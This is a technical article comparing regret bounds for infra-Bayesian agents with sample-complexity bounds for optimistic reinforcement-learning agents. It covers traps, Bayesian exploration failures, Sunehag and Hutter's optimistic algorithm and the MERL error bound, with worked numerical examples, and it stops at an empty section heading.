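# Regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents compared with sample-complexity bounds for optimistic agents

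## Environments, hypotheses and two ways of counting a learner's losses

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from reward. An agent takes an action, its environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent has to collect as much reward as it can, but it does not know the environment's rules at the start. Much of the theory consists of proofs that an agent of a certain design will act nearly as well as possible after a limited amount of loss.

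Two lines of work have sought such guarantees without assuming that the world is simple. Between 2012 and 2015, Peter Sunehag, Marcus Hutter and Tor Lattimore proved them for optimistic agents, which act on the most favourable hypothesis that experience has not yet ruled out. From 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed a theory of infra-Bayesian agents. These agents use hypotheses that leave part of the world's behaviour unspecified, and they rank their options by the worst case their hypotheses allow. The two sets of theorems bound different quantities under different assumptions, so comparing them requires careful definitions.

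### Agents, environments and value

The record of all actions, observations and rewards so far is the *history*, h. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing the next action from the history. An *environment* is a rule giving the probabilities of the next observation and reward from the history and the latest action. Most of the field works with narrower kinds of environment. In a *bandit*, the reward depends only on the latest action. In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the latest observation, called the state, sums up everything in the past that matters. A general environment may respond at step 1,000 to something the agent did at step 3. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) point out in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* that full histories never recur, so an agent cannot estimate probabilities by averaging over repeated visits to the same situation.

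Rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent with *discount factor* γ, a number below 1, weighs a reward k steps ahead by γ to the power k. The *value* of a policy is its expected discounted reward from the current history on:

V^π(h) = E[ rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … | h ]

V*(h) stands for the highest value that any policy attains from h.

With γ = 0.9, a steady reward of 1 has the value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. This number, 1/(1−γ), is the *effective horizon*, a rough count of how many future steps matter. The first ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and it takes 44 steps to cover 99%. The doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the idea exact by fixing a tolerance ε and taking the smallest number of steps after which at most a share ε of the weight remains. The effective horizon grows fast as γ approaches 1, reaching 100,000 steps at γ = 0.99999. Sunehag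 and Hutter (2015) remark in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* that simulating that far ahead at every step would be completely infeasible.

Sunehag and Hutter define value as the plain sum above, so it ranges from 0 to 1/(1−γ). The thesis divides that sum by the total weight, so its values lie between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a shortfall of 0.1 on the first scale is a shortfall of 0.01 on the second, and any bound that depends on ε changes accordingly.

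The agent starts with a *hypothesis class*, the set of models it will consider. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment belongs to this class. Sunehag and Hutter also prove results that replace realizability with *dominance*. Under dominance, the true environment can be outside the class, but each hypothesis must give every event at least some fixed fraction of the event's true probability.

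### Counting bad steps, or adding up lost reward

A time step is an *ε-error* if V*(h) − V^π(h) is greater than ε, where h is the history the agent has reached. Both values start from h, which the agent's own earlier actions helped to produce, so the agent is compared with the best that any policy could still do from there. *Sample complexity* is a bound Λ on the number of these errors. In every environment of the class, the probability that the agent makes more than Λ of them is below a chosen small δ. The count doesn't depend on how far the difference in value exceeds ε or when the error occurs, so an agent may go a million steps without an error and then make one. The thesis lists a stricter requirement, that all errors occur by some fixed step.

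*Regret* over T rounds is a benchmark's total reward minus the agent's expected total reward, both counted from the first step. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses the best policy of someone who knows the environment as the benchmark and does not discount rewards.

The two measures can conflict even in a three-step game. At step 1 the agent chooses between two doors. The right-hand door gives a reward of 0 and leads to a room where every action gives 0. The left-hand door gives a reward of 1 and leads to a room where, at steps 2 and 3, a good action gives 1 and a sloppy one gives 0.7. Because the game ends after step 3, values can be plain sums of rewards, and the best possible total is 3. Let ε be 0.2. Agent A takes the right-hand door. Agent B takes the left-hand door and then acts sloppily twice.

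| | Rewards | Regret | Value gap at steps 1, 2, 3 | ε-errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Agent B | 1, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 | 3 |

Agent A loses everything and has the better error count. After its one mistake there is nothing left to win, so nothing it does can fall short of the best. Agent B collects four fifths of the available reward and is in error at every step. (Its first step counts as an error even though it picked the correct door, because the value of a policy includes the sloppiness still to come.)

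A policy's regret can also grow slowly while its number of errors is infinite. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit with two arms, one always paying 1 and the other always 0, and a policy that pulls the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, .... The policy pulls that arm ten times in the first 1,000 steps, for a regret of 10, and its total regret grows only with the logarithm of T. Most theorists would call that regret excellent. But at each of those pulls the policy's value is at least 1 below the optimal value, so it makes infinitely many ε-errors for any ε under 1, and no sample-complexity bound can hold for it.

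### Traps

Agent A fell into a *trap*, a situation that an action can lead to and from which the agent can never recover good reward. The standard illustration, from a 2005 book by Hutter, has two environments and two actions. In one environment, the first action leads to hell (the minimum reward forever) and the second leads to heaven (the maximum reward forever). In the other environment, the two actions are swapped. The agent has no way to learn which environment it is in before its first choice.

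Suppose the minimum is 0, the maximum is 1, and the agent picks the first action with probability p. Its regret over T steps is pT in one environment and (1−p)T in the other. These add up to T for any p, so in at least one environment its regret is at least T/2. No algorithm can avoid this, because the agent can only learn which environment it is in by making the irrevocable choice.

The same pair gives a very low sample complexity, because every agent makes at most one ε-error in either environment. An agent in hell has V^π(h) = 0, but V*(h) is also 0 because no policy can get out, so the agent makes no ε-errors from the second step on. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that, under bounds like theirs, an agent that can self-destruct can achieve subsequent optimality by doing so. They want agents that also choose rationally by some independent standard, but admit that this cannot prevent disaster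 either. They also consider having a pessimist first rule out every action that would be disastrous in some environment of the class, then having an optimist choose among the rest. In the heaven-and-hell pair, the pessimist would rule out both actions.

Leike and colleagues add that an agent required to come close to optimal in every environment of a rich class has to explore the traps, in case one of them leads to high reward.

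Regret bounds need an assumption that rules out traps, while sample-complexity bounds do not, because their benchmark also drops when the agent falls into one. The assumption can be built into the setting. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies repeated rounds in which the same actions are always available and what a hypothesis guarantees for an action does not depend on earlier rounds. A round can be a whole episode in an MDP, so a mistake can ruin the rest of that episode but not later ones.

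### One number for the whole class

In a row of N buttons, one gives a reward of 1 at every press and the rest give 0. The class has N environments, one for each position of the rewarding button. An agent that tries the buttons in order and stays with the one that gives a reward makes at most N − 1 ε-errors, for ε below 1, in any of these environments. This bound is *uniform* because a single number, computable in advance, holds for the whole class.

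Now suppose the row is infinite. In each environment the agent still finds the button after finitely many errors and acts optimally from then on. But the button may be arbitrarily far along the row, so no single number bounds the errors in all environments. The guarantee is therefore only *asymptotic*, meaning that in each environment the gap V*(h) − V^π(h) goes to zero, at no stated rate. Regret bounds can also be uniform or asymptotic. A bound of 5√T on regret in every environment of the class is uniform, while a guarantee that regret divided by T tends to zero in each environment is asymptotic and sets no limit on how long this takes.

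Realizability requires the class to contain the true environment, and the safest way to ensure this is to make the class very large. The thesis includes every computable environment, on the ground that current physics is computable and nothing suggests that the universe is not. In exchange it gives up rates, judging concrete finite-time guarantees "likely impossible" for a class of that size. Lattimore and colleagues find that compact classes have uniform sample-complexity bounds, while without compactness there is in general no finite bound. Roughly, a class is compact if, for any desired accuracy, some finite list of its hypotheses approximates all the others.

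A small hypothesis class has good bounds, but it may not contain the true environment. Appel and Kosoy think it usually doesn't when the agent is in the physical world. An exact Markovian description of the real world would need an astronomically large set of states, and the world's computational complexity is far beyond that of any agent inside it. I see no way around this argument for small classes of exact models, so the remaining option is to allow inexact hypotheses.

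### Beliefs with a range

A *credal set* is a nonempty closed convex set of probability distributions. The *worst-case expectation* of a payoff is its smallest expectation under any distribution in the set, and the best-case expectation is its largest. If an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7, its credal set contains every distribution with a chance of heads in that interval. A ticket that pays 1 on heads then has a worst-case expectation of 0.4 and a best-case expectation of 0.7. Requiring the set to be convex does not affect either value, because expectations are linear in the probabilities and so adding mixtures of distributions already in the set does not change the minimum or maximum.

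Suppose an agent can choose between the ticket and a sure payment of 0.5. Infra-Bayesian agents follow the *maximin* rule, which picks the option with the highest worst-case expectation. They take the payment, because the ticket's worst-case expectation is 0.4. Optimistic agents take the ticket, whose best-case expectation is 0.7, because they follow the *maxmax* rule and pick the option with the highest best-case expectation. They apply this rule to whole policies and to the environments they still consider possible.

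An old objection to maxmax is that it can accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Suppose a ticket that pays 1 on heads costs 0.65 and a matching ticket for tails costs 0.55. The best-case expectations are 0.7 and 0.6, so an optimist buys both for 1.20 and collects exactly 1 however the coin falls. Sunehag and Hutter, who derive the rule from axioms about which bets to accept and which to reject, reply that their agent takes one bet at a time, and that an outcome may be visible only to someone who has bet on it. What the agent learns from an early bet can then make up for a loss on it. They note that the same axioms with acceptance and rejection reversed yield the pessimistic rule. Their case for optimism is thus about selective exploration. An optimist won't try an option whose return lies somewhere between 0 and 0.3 when another is sure to return at least 0.7, whereas an agent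 that seeks out uncertainty for its own sake might.

In Appel and Kosoy's theory, nature, the usual name for whatever determines the outcomes, may choose a new bias from the interval on every round, even in response to the agent's past play. This is broader than using the interval to describe one coin with a fixed but unknown bias, where enough tosses would shrink the interval to a point. One of their examples is a household robot that can predict the objects it handles fairly well with fixed probabilities, but can describe the people around it only by a set of distributions. Under this reading, the true environment only has to be consistent with some hypothesis in the class. That assumption is much weaker than realizability, though a coin that lands heads 30% of the time would still violate it.

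The benchmark for regret also changes, to the maximin value (the highest worst-case expectation that any action guarantees) multiplied by the number of rounds. With the ticket and the sure payment on offer, the maximin value is 0.5 per round. An agent that always takes the payment has zero regret by this standard, even if the coin lands heads 65% of the time. Against the best policy for the true coin, its regret would be 0.15 per round.

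This means that an agent with a single hypothesis never has to learn anything. Now suppose the agent has a second hypothesis, that the chance of heads lies between 0.6 and 0.7. The maximin value under that hypothesis is 0.6, so an agent that never buys a ticket has a regret of 0.1 per round against it. A coin with a 0.65 chance of heads is consistent with both hypotheses. To keep its regret low against each, the agent has to find out whether the better guarantee holds, and it can learn this from the coin only by betting. Appel and Kosoy state the general fact that an algorithm with low regret on every hypothesis in the class earns, on average, at least about as much as the highest maximin value among the true hypotheses.

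## 2002–2012: optimistic agents for finite classes of environments

Before 2012, the main general method for acting in an unknown environment was Bayesian. A Bayesian agent starts with a class of possible environments, gives each environment ν a positive weight w(ν), with the weights adding up to 1, and follows the policy with the highest weighted average value. Hutter's agent AIXI does this for the class of all computable environments, with larger weights for simpler ones.

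Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) calls a policy self-optimizing if its average reward approaches the best possible average in every environment of a given class. It shows that if any self-optimizing policy exists for a class, then the Bayesian agent is self-optimizing too. For the proof, suppose that some policy falls short of the optimum by Δ(ν) in each environment ν. The Bayesian policy maximizes average value with weights w(ν), so its weighted average shortfall is at most the sum of w(ν)Δ(ν) over the class. Shortfalls are never negative, so its shortfall in the true environment μ is at most that sum divided by w(μ). If the other policy's shortfalls tend to zero, the Bayesian agent's shortfall does too.

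Hutter's example of a class that has a self-optimizing policy is the class of ergodic MDPs, in which some policy visits every state infinitely often. For discounted rewards, he also requires the effective horizon to grow without limit as the agent ages. Geometric discounting, with its fixed γ, fails this condition because its horizon is constant.

Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, replaced the condition on states with one on rewards. In a *value-stable* environment, an agent that takes k bad actions and then learns which environment it is in can still catch up with an agent that acted optimally from the start, except for a loss that is small relative to k. They proved that for every countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy attains the best long-run average reward in every environment in the class.

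They also showed that the allowed loss cannot be as large as k. Their counterexample has two actions, a and b. In the base environment, a always gives reward 1 and b always gives 0. In variant s, b starts to give reward 2 once the agent has taken b more times in a row than it has ever taken a, provided that it has taken a at least s times. Testing for the higher reward therefore takes more steps than the agent has so far spent on a. An agent that does well in every variant has to repeat the test for ever larger s. In the base environment, these tests repeatedly lower its average reward to 1/2 or less, when it could have had 1.

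### No agent learns every computable environment

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would act optimally on average, in the limit, in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that AIXI, like any Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over this class, eventually stops exploring. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter then asked whether any other kind of agent could succeed. They considered only deterministic environments and defined two standards. A *strongly asymptotically optimal* agent's gap V*(h) − V^π(h) goes to zero in every environment of the class. For a *weakly asymptotically optimal* agent, only the gap's average over time has to go to zero, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

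No deterministic policy meets the strong standard under any computable discounting. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that becomes optimal in this environment must stop making long runs of "down" from some step T on. Now suppose a second environment is identical until step T, but after that, a run of "down" covering a quarter of the discount weight makes every later "down" give a reward of 1. The agent never makes such a run, so it never observes the difference. Its value stays at 1/2 or below, while always choosing "down" has a value of at least 3/4.

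This argument requires the agent's future actions to be fixed, so that T exists, and it can fail for a policy that randomises. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent that meets the strong standard when the environment is computable and the horizon is bounded, though the agent itself is not computable.

Whether any policy meets the weak standard depends on computability and on how far ahead the agent looks. No computable deterministic policy meets it, because some computable environment runs the policy's program and gives reward 1 for whichever action the policy does not choose. If the policy need not be computable, it can succeed under geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that lists all computable environments and acts as if the first one that fits the history were the true one. At step t it also starts, with probability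 1/t, a burst of about log t random actions. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, but the share of the agent's time they take up shrinks to zero.

With discount weights of 1/(k(k+1)) at step k, the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, and no policy meets even the weak standard. A test that starts at step t may have to last another t steps, which is the same obstacle as in Ryabko and Hutter's counterexample. Yet these weights are almost the same as 1/k², under which, according to Hutter, Bayesian agents succeed in ergodic MDPs. A longer horizon makes exploration more worthwhile, and the necessary tests do not get longer in an MDP with a fixed number of states, but in the class of all computable environments they can grow along with the horizon.

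### A Bayesian agent that never leaves home

Bayesian agents can also fail in a class of just two environments. Sunehag and Hutter gave an example in 2015 with six states in a row, s1 to s6. The agent starts at s1 and can step left or right. The reward is 0 at s1 and −1 at each of s2 to s5. At s6, the reward is +1 in environment ν1 and −1 in environment ν2.

Suppose γ is 0.9, the agent receives each reward on arrival, and it gives both environments a weight of 1/2. In ν1, the penalties on the way to s6 total −3.44 and the rewards for staying there total 6.56, for a net value of 3.12. In ν2, the agent learns which environment it is in when it reaches s6, and has to walk back through four more bad states. It receives nine penalties, which total −6.13. The average of the two outcomes is −1.50, and staying at s1 is worth 0, so the Bayesian agent stays.

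Both environments give a reward of 0 at s1, so the agent's observations never change its weights, and it stays at s1 forever. If ν1 is the true environment, the agent's value is 3.12 below the optimum at every step, so it makes infinitely many ε-errors for any ε below 3.12.

Both environments are ergodic MDPs, and a more patient Bayesian agent, with γ above about 0.93, would explore this line. But for any fixed γ, there is a longer line that the agent would not explore. Sunehag and Hutter point out that the agent would also explore if its class contained a third environment with a very high reward at s6, since that would raise the average.

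An optimistic agent walks right because the best value under ν1, 3.12, is higher than the best value under ν2, 0. This requires neither patience nor a third environment. If ν2 is the true environment, the agent incurs the nine penalties once, returns to s1 and stays there.

### The algorithm for deterministic environments

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) applies this rule to any finite class M of deterministic environments that contains the true environment μ. A deterministic environment predicts exactly one observation and reward for each history and action, so one wrong prediction refutes it. V^π_ν(h) denotes the value of policy π in environment ν from history h on. The agent proceeds as follows:

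1. Among all policies π and all environments ν still in the class, choose the pair (π*, ν*) with the highest value V^π_ν(h). In case of a tie, take the environment that comes first in a fixed list.
2. Take the action that π* prescribes, and observe the result.
3. Delete every environment that predicted a different result.
4. If ν* is still in the class, continue from step 2 with the same pair. Otherwise return to step 1.

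The algorithm has no separate exploration phase. The agent tests a hypothesis only when that hypothesis predicts more reward than any other, and does so by trying to collect that reward.

Step 4 keeps the old pair without checking that it is still the best one. The check is unnecessary because of a *time-consistency* lemma: a pair that has the highest value at time t still has it at any later time u, provided that the agent has followed π* and nothing has refuted ν*. To prove this, suppose that some other pair (π′, ν′) had a higher value at time u. Let C be the discounted reward that the agent collected between t and u. Since ν′ has also survived, it predicted exactly those rewards for those actions. Now consider the policy that copies π* until time u and then switches to π′. Seen from time t, its value in ν′ is

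C + γ^(u−t) · V^π′_ν′(h_u) > C + γ^(u−t) · V^π*_ν*(h_u) = V^π*_ν*(h_t).

So at time t there was already a pair with a higher value than (π*, ν*), which contradicts how the agent chose.

Eventual optimality now follows in a few lines. The class is finite, so there is a last deletion, at some time T. The agent never deletes μ, which always predicts correctly. From T on, nothing refutes the current ν*, and by the lemma the pair (π*, ν*) remains the best one. Because ν* correctly predicts everything that happens under π*, the policy earns exactly what ν* promises. That promise is the highest in the class, so it is at least the best value attainable in μ:

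V^π*_μ(h) = V^π*_ν*(h) ≥ V*_μ(h).

No policy has a value above V*_μ(h), so the two sides are equal and the agent is optimal at every step from T on.

The optimistic agent may believe in the wrong environment forever. Its hypothesis can be false about actions that it never takes, but these errors are harmless, because no surviving hypothesis, including the true one, assigns those actions a higher value than the agent already expects to get. The Bayesian agent at s1 also has beliefs that nothing contradicts, but its error is harmful, because it expects a value of 0 where the true value is 3.12.

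The result is consistent with the 2011 impossibility proof. That proof uses an environment whose bonus becomes available only after the agent has given up long runs of "down". A finite class contains only finitely many such environments, so there is a latest time at which a bonus becomes available, and an optimistic agent keeps testing until it has refuted every hypothesis under which it could earn more than 1/2. Restricting the class in this way allows the optimistic agent to be eventually optimal at every step, while Lattimore and Hutter's agent continues its random bursts forever.

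### Counting the errors

The number of ε-errors is bounded, but the time T is not, because a false hypothesis may make its first wrong prediction arbitrarily late.

Values here are plain discounted sums, so all rewards more than ℓ steps ahead together contribute at most γ^ℓ/(1−γ) to a value. Setting this equal to ε gives

ℓ = log(ε(1−γ)) / log γ.

Suppose that nothing refutes ν* during the next ℓ steps. Over those steps the agent earns exactly what ν* promised, and only the later part of the promise, worth at most ε, can fail. The agent's value is then at least V^π*_ν*(h) − ε, and because of optimism this is at least V*_μ(h) − ε. So the current step is not an ε-error. Every ε-error must lie within the ℓ steps before a refutation of the current hypothesis. There are fewer than |M| refutations, where |M| is the number of environments in the class, because each one deletes an environment and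 μ always survives. The number of ε-errors is therefore at most |M|·ℓ. Since log γ ≤ γ − 1, this is at most

|M| · log(ε(1−γ)) / (γ−1).

For 100 environments, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the logarithm of 0.01 is −4.605, and dividing it by −0.01 gives 460.5. The bound is about 46,000 steps. It is a product of three factors:

- 100 for the number of environments, because the agent may have to refute almost all of them one by one.
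- 100 for the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), because a false promise can take about that long to fail.
- 4.6 for the logarithm, because rewards beyond the effective horizon still matter until their total weight falls to ε. (An ε of 1 is one per cent of the largest possible value, which is 100.)

Ten times as many environments would raise the bound to about 460,000. Raising γ to 0.999 would have the same effect if ε also rose to 10, which keeps it at one per cent of the largest value. Cutting ε from 1 to 0.1 would raise the bound only to about 69,000. But the bound goes to infinity as ε goes to zero, so the theorem on exact optimality needs a separate proof.

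An agent's error count comes closer to the bound when wrong hypotheses take longer to refute. In the earlier row of buttons, a wrong hypothesis fails at the first press, so 100 buttons lead to at most 99 errors. Suppose the buttons are replaced with 100 corridors, each 200 steps long, in which the agent cannot turn back. One corridor leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the others lead back to the start. An optimist whose list puts the right corridor last walks down 99 wrong ones, and with the same γ and ε, about 19,600 of its steps are ε-errors. In some classes, then, the number of errors does scale with the product of class size and horizon, although the bound here is more than twice the actual number.

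The factor |M| causes the most trouble in practice, because ten independent yes-or-no questions about the world already give 1,024 environments, and each further question doubles the number. Sunehag and Hutter later reduced this factor for environments built from shared laws.

The agent described so far keeps its hypothesis for as long as it can. Sunehag and Hutter call such an agent conservative. They call an agent liberal if it chooses a most promising pair again at every step, so it may switch between equally promising pairs. In 2015 they extended the optimality theorem to liberal agents and argued that the error bound also holds for them.

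### Stochastic environments

Observations rarely rule out a stochastic hypothesis completely. For example, no sequence of coin tosses can contradict the hypothesis that the chance of heads is 0.6, even if the true chance is 0.5. The agent therefore has to delete hypotheses that have become implausible. For each environment ν, let ν(h) be the probability that ν assigns to the observations and rewards in the history h, given the agent's actions. The 2012 algorithm fixes a threshold z between 0 and 1 and deletes ν as soon as ν(h) is less than z times the highest probability that any environment in the class assigns to h. At every step, the agent follows the policy with the highest value in any remaining environment. It has to choose again each time because a stochastic hypothesis can stop being the most promising one without being deleted.

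The danger is that the agent deletes the true environment after a run of bad luck. For a rival ν, consider the ratio ν(h)/μ(h). It starts at 1, and under the true probabilities its expected next value never exceeds its current value. By an inequality due to the mathematician Joseph Doob, the probability that such a ratio ever reaches 1/z is at most z. The agent deletes μ only if the ratio for one of the |M| − 1 rivals exceeds 1/z. So the probability that μ survives forever is at least

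1 − z(|M| − 1).

With 100 environments and z = 0.0001, this is about 99%.

A small z makes the agent safer but slower. If the chance of heads is 0.5 in the true environment and 0.6 in a rival, each head multiplies the rival's ratio by 1.2 and each tail multiplies it by 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio falls by about 0.02 per toss on average, so the ratio takes roughly 450 tosses to fall to 0.0001. If the rival's chance of heads is 0.55, this takes about 1,800 tosses.

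The convergence proof relies on a *merging of opinions* theorem. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classical version in 1962, and Hutter generalised it in 2009. For any rival ν, with probability 1, either the ratio ν(h)/μ(h) goes to zero and the agent eventually deletes ν, or the predictions of ν and μ merge. Merging means that the *total variation distance* between them, the largest difference in the probability they give to any future event, goes to zero. These predictions are for the agent's own policy, so a surviving rival may still be badly wrong about what would happen under other policies.

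If two environments are within d of each other in total variation, the values of the agent's policy in them differ by at most d/(1−γ). Because the class is finite, there is a time after which the agent deletes no more environments and its policy has nearly the same value in all those that remain.

The last step is to show that the policy is then nearly optimal. The difficulty is that the agent may switch hypotheses at every step. If it always followed the same hypothesis, near-optimality would be immediate, because the value which that hypothesis predicts is at least V*_μ(h) and nearly correct. Sunehag and Hutter's full proof, published in 2015, constructs a patchwork environment that behaves, at each history, like the hypothesis the agent follows there. They show by induction that the policy's value in the patchwork is at least the highest value that any hypothesis in the class predicts.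 The hypotheses that make up the patchwork all assign the policy nearly the same value, so its value in the patchwork is also close to its value in μ. The agent therefore comes within any given ε of the optimum and stays there, with probability at least 1 − z(|M| − 1).

The theorem does not bound how long this takes or how many errors the agent makes. In the deterministic case, a single disagreement between the current hypothesis and the observations removes the hypothesis, so each environment accounts for at most ℓ errors. In the stochastic case, a disagreement only shifts a ratio, so an error bound would have to count the steps needed to push a false hypothesis below the threshold, including steps on which the agent's actions reveal little. The merging theorem guarantees that the ratio eventually converges but gives no estimate of when. Sunehag and Hutter left error bounds for stochastic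 classes to future work, and the first appeared a year later.

### Compact classes

Even a coin with an unknown chance of heads corresponds to infinitely many environments, one for each possible chance. Sunehag and Hutter extended their result for finite classes to compact ones. If an accuracy of ε is enough, they propose choosing a finite list of environments such that every environment in the class is close to one on the list, then running the finite algorithm on that list.

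The 2012 paper measures closeness by the largest total variation distance over all histories and policies, and gives the class of MDPs with a given number of states as an example of a compact class. Taken literally, this distance is too strict for that example. Two coins with chances of heads of 0.5 and 0.51 are at the maximum distance of 1, because one can tell them apart with certainty from the long-run share of heads. No finite list can then approximate all coins, or all MDPs with the same number of states. In 2015 Sunehag and Hutter also allowed a distance that compares only the values of policies, as Lattimore and colleagues had done in 2013. Under that distance, coins with similar chances of heads are close.

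Reaching every accuracy with one algorithm is harder, because no finite list of environments is enough and the likelihood test would probably exclude the true environment at some point. The modified algorithm of 2012 therefore also keeps every environment within a certain radius of one that passes the test. The radius must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that, with some probability p, the true environment always stays within it. The ratios ν(h)/μ(h) must also converge for all members of the class at once, as they do in any countable class. Sunehag and Hutter prove that under these conditions, with probability p, the agent eventually comes within every ε > 0 of the optimum and stays there. The theorem assumes a suitable radius rather than constructing one. Earlier optimistic algorithms for MDPs calculate the radius by counting visits to each state and action, which is possible only because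 states recur.

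## 2013: a sample-complexity bound for stochastic environments, and its limits

In 2013, Lattimore and colleagues supplied the missing error bound for stochastic environments. It holds for any finite class of N environments that contains the true one. Their algorithm, Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL), takes as input the class, the accuracy ε and the permitted probability of failure δ.

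Earlier algorithms for bandits and MDPs delete a model when its probabilities are too far from the observed frequencies. If an agent has taken an action 1,000 times in the same state and reached a particular next state 620 times, it can reject a model in which that transition has probability 0.5. When histories don't recur, the agent has no such frequencies to compare with a model's probabilities.

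MERL instead tests predictions of the discounted return, the sum of discounted rewards over a stretch of time. Every model predicts a return for every policy from every history. The histories are all different, but the agent can add up the prediction errors across them. For the true model, these errors average to zero.

### How MERL explores

Values are again plain discounted sums between 0 and 1/(1−γ). MERL looks ahead

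d = 1/(1−γ) · log(8/((1−γ)ε))

steps, because all rewards after that are worth at most ε/8. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, d is about 670. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Take every policy that is optimal in some surviving model. For each of these policies, find the surviving models that predict the highest and the lowest return over the next d steps. Choose the policy for which the difference Δ between the two predictions is largest.
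2. If Δ is at most ε/4, take one action from the optimal policy of the first surviving model on a fixed list, and return to step 1.
3. If Δ is larger, follow the chosen policy for d steps. This is an *exploration phase*. Record the return R.
4. Give the model with the high prediction a score of (1−γ)(prediction − R), and give the model with the low prediction a score of (1−γ)(R − prediction).
5. Delete a model if its scores add up to more than chance can plausibly explain. Return to step 1.

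Suppose one model predicts a return of 60, another predicts 20, and the policy's true value over these d steps is 50. If the agent receives 47, the first model scores 0.13 and the second 0.27. Their expected scores are 0.10 and 0.30. As long as the true model survives, the true value lies between the two predictions, so the expected scores are nonnegative and sum to (1−γ)Δ. At least one prediction is therefore off by Δ/2 or more. If one of the two is the true model, its expected score is zero.

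MERL deletes a model with n scores when their sum reaches

√(2n · log(n/δ₁)),

where δ₁ is much smaller than δ to allow for the large number of tests. It keeps separate sums for different sizes of disagreement: one for phases with Δ between ε/4 and ε/2, one for those between ε/2 and ε, and so on, up to the largest possible value. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 there are nine such bands. MERL also tests a model only when n reaches certain values, which for 100 models are about 2.6% apart. Fewer tests mean fewer chances to delete the true model after a run of bad luck.

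Small disagreements account for most of the data the agent needs to learn. For 100 models and δ = 0.01, a model whose predictions are wrong by 30 on average fails the test after about 520 scores in a band. A model that is wrong by 0.125, half the smallest disagreement that triggers exploration, fails after about 45 million.

### The three lemmas

The first lemma is that the true model survives with probability at least 1 − δ/4. Its scores behave like winnings in a fair game, with an expectation of zero in each phase and no score larger than 1. Azuma's inequality limits how far their total can drift, which implies that the true model fails a test after n scores with probability at most δ₁/n. Lattimore and colleagues chose δ₁ so that these probabilities add to less than δ/4 over all tests and bands.

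The second lemma bounds the number of exploration phases. The bound would be easy to prove if the agent could tell which of the two models was wrong in each phase. It would count the phase against that model alone and eliminate each false model after roughly 1/(ε²(1−γ)²) phases. Because the agent can't tell, a false model may also receive scores in many phases where the other model was wrong. Those scores add noise to its total but little or no evidence.

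The proof deals with this by averaging. Each phase adds one appearance for each of its two models, and in at least half of all appearances the model is substantially wrong. It follows that, for at least one model,

(its share of all appearances) × (the share of its own appearances in which it is substantially wrong)² ≥ 1/(4N).

The total evidence against this model grows faster than the noise in it. If a band contained many more than N/(Δ²(1−γ)²) phases, up to logarithmic factors, a test would have failed to eliminate the model despite overwhelming evidence against it, which is very unlikely. The number of exploration phases is therefore at most proportional to N, up to logarithmic factors.

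The third lemma is needed because MERL can be in error even when it isn't exploring. When the surviving models agree to within ε/4, MERL's current policy is within 5ε/8 of the optimum. But MERL may abandon this policy to explore at any time in the next d steps, and the expected loss from doing so already counts at the current step. (Agent B was in error at the first step of the three-step game for the same reason.) The total loss can exceed ε only if there is a substantial chance that MERL will start exploring soon.

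Lattimore and colleagues group such errors into *failure phases* of d steps each. If there were too many failure phases, the chances of exploration would add up to more exploration phases than the second lemma allows. They use separate bands because even a small chance of exploring can cause an error when the disagreement is large, but exploration phases with large disagreements are rarer.

They point out that the third lemma would be unnecessary if an error were defined more leniently, as a step whose action loses more than ε in value even when the agent plays optimally afterwards.

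### The size of the bound

Every ε-error lies in an exploration phase or a failure phase, and both kinds last d steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of ε-errors is therefore at most d times the number of phases, which gives

Õ( N/(ε²(1−γ)³) · log²( N/(δε(1−γ)) ) ).

The Õ notation omits constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The deterministic bound grew with the number of environments times the effective horizon. The new bound adds a factor of 1/(ε²(1−γ)²) because the agent has to distinguish prediction errors from random noise. Halving ε roughly quadruples the bound. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 while keeping ε at one per cent of the largest possible value increases the bound about tenfold, because the effective horizon grows tenfold while ε(1−γ) stays the same.

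For 100 models, γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the full expression in the theorem is the product of these factors:

| Factor | Size | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| N/(ε²(1−γ)³) | 100,000,000 | models, noise and horizon |
| 2¹⁶ | 65,536 | constants in the proof |
| squared logarithm | about 1,390 | reliability over many tests |
| number of bands, plus one | 10 | failure and exploration phases |
| logarithm in d | 6.7 | rewards beyond the effective horizon |

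The product is about 6 × 10¹⁷ steps, which would take 19,000 years at a million steps per second. The deterministic bound for the same N, γ and ε was about 46,000 steps. MERL's bound may be even higher, because the terms for failure phases in the proof add up to a constant of 2²⁰ instead of the stated 2¹⁶. That correction would raise the total to about 9 × 10¹⁸ steps.

The theorem also does not bound computing time. Lattimore and colleagues note that finding the optimal policies takes time exponential in the horizon, even if each model can produce its probabilities in constant time. With two actions and a horizon of 670 steps, there are more than 10²⁰⁰ action sequences.

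### Which factors are necessary

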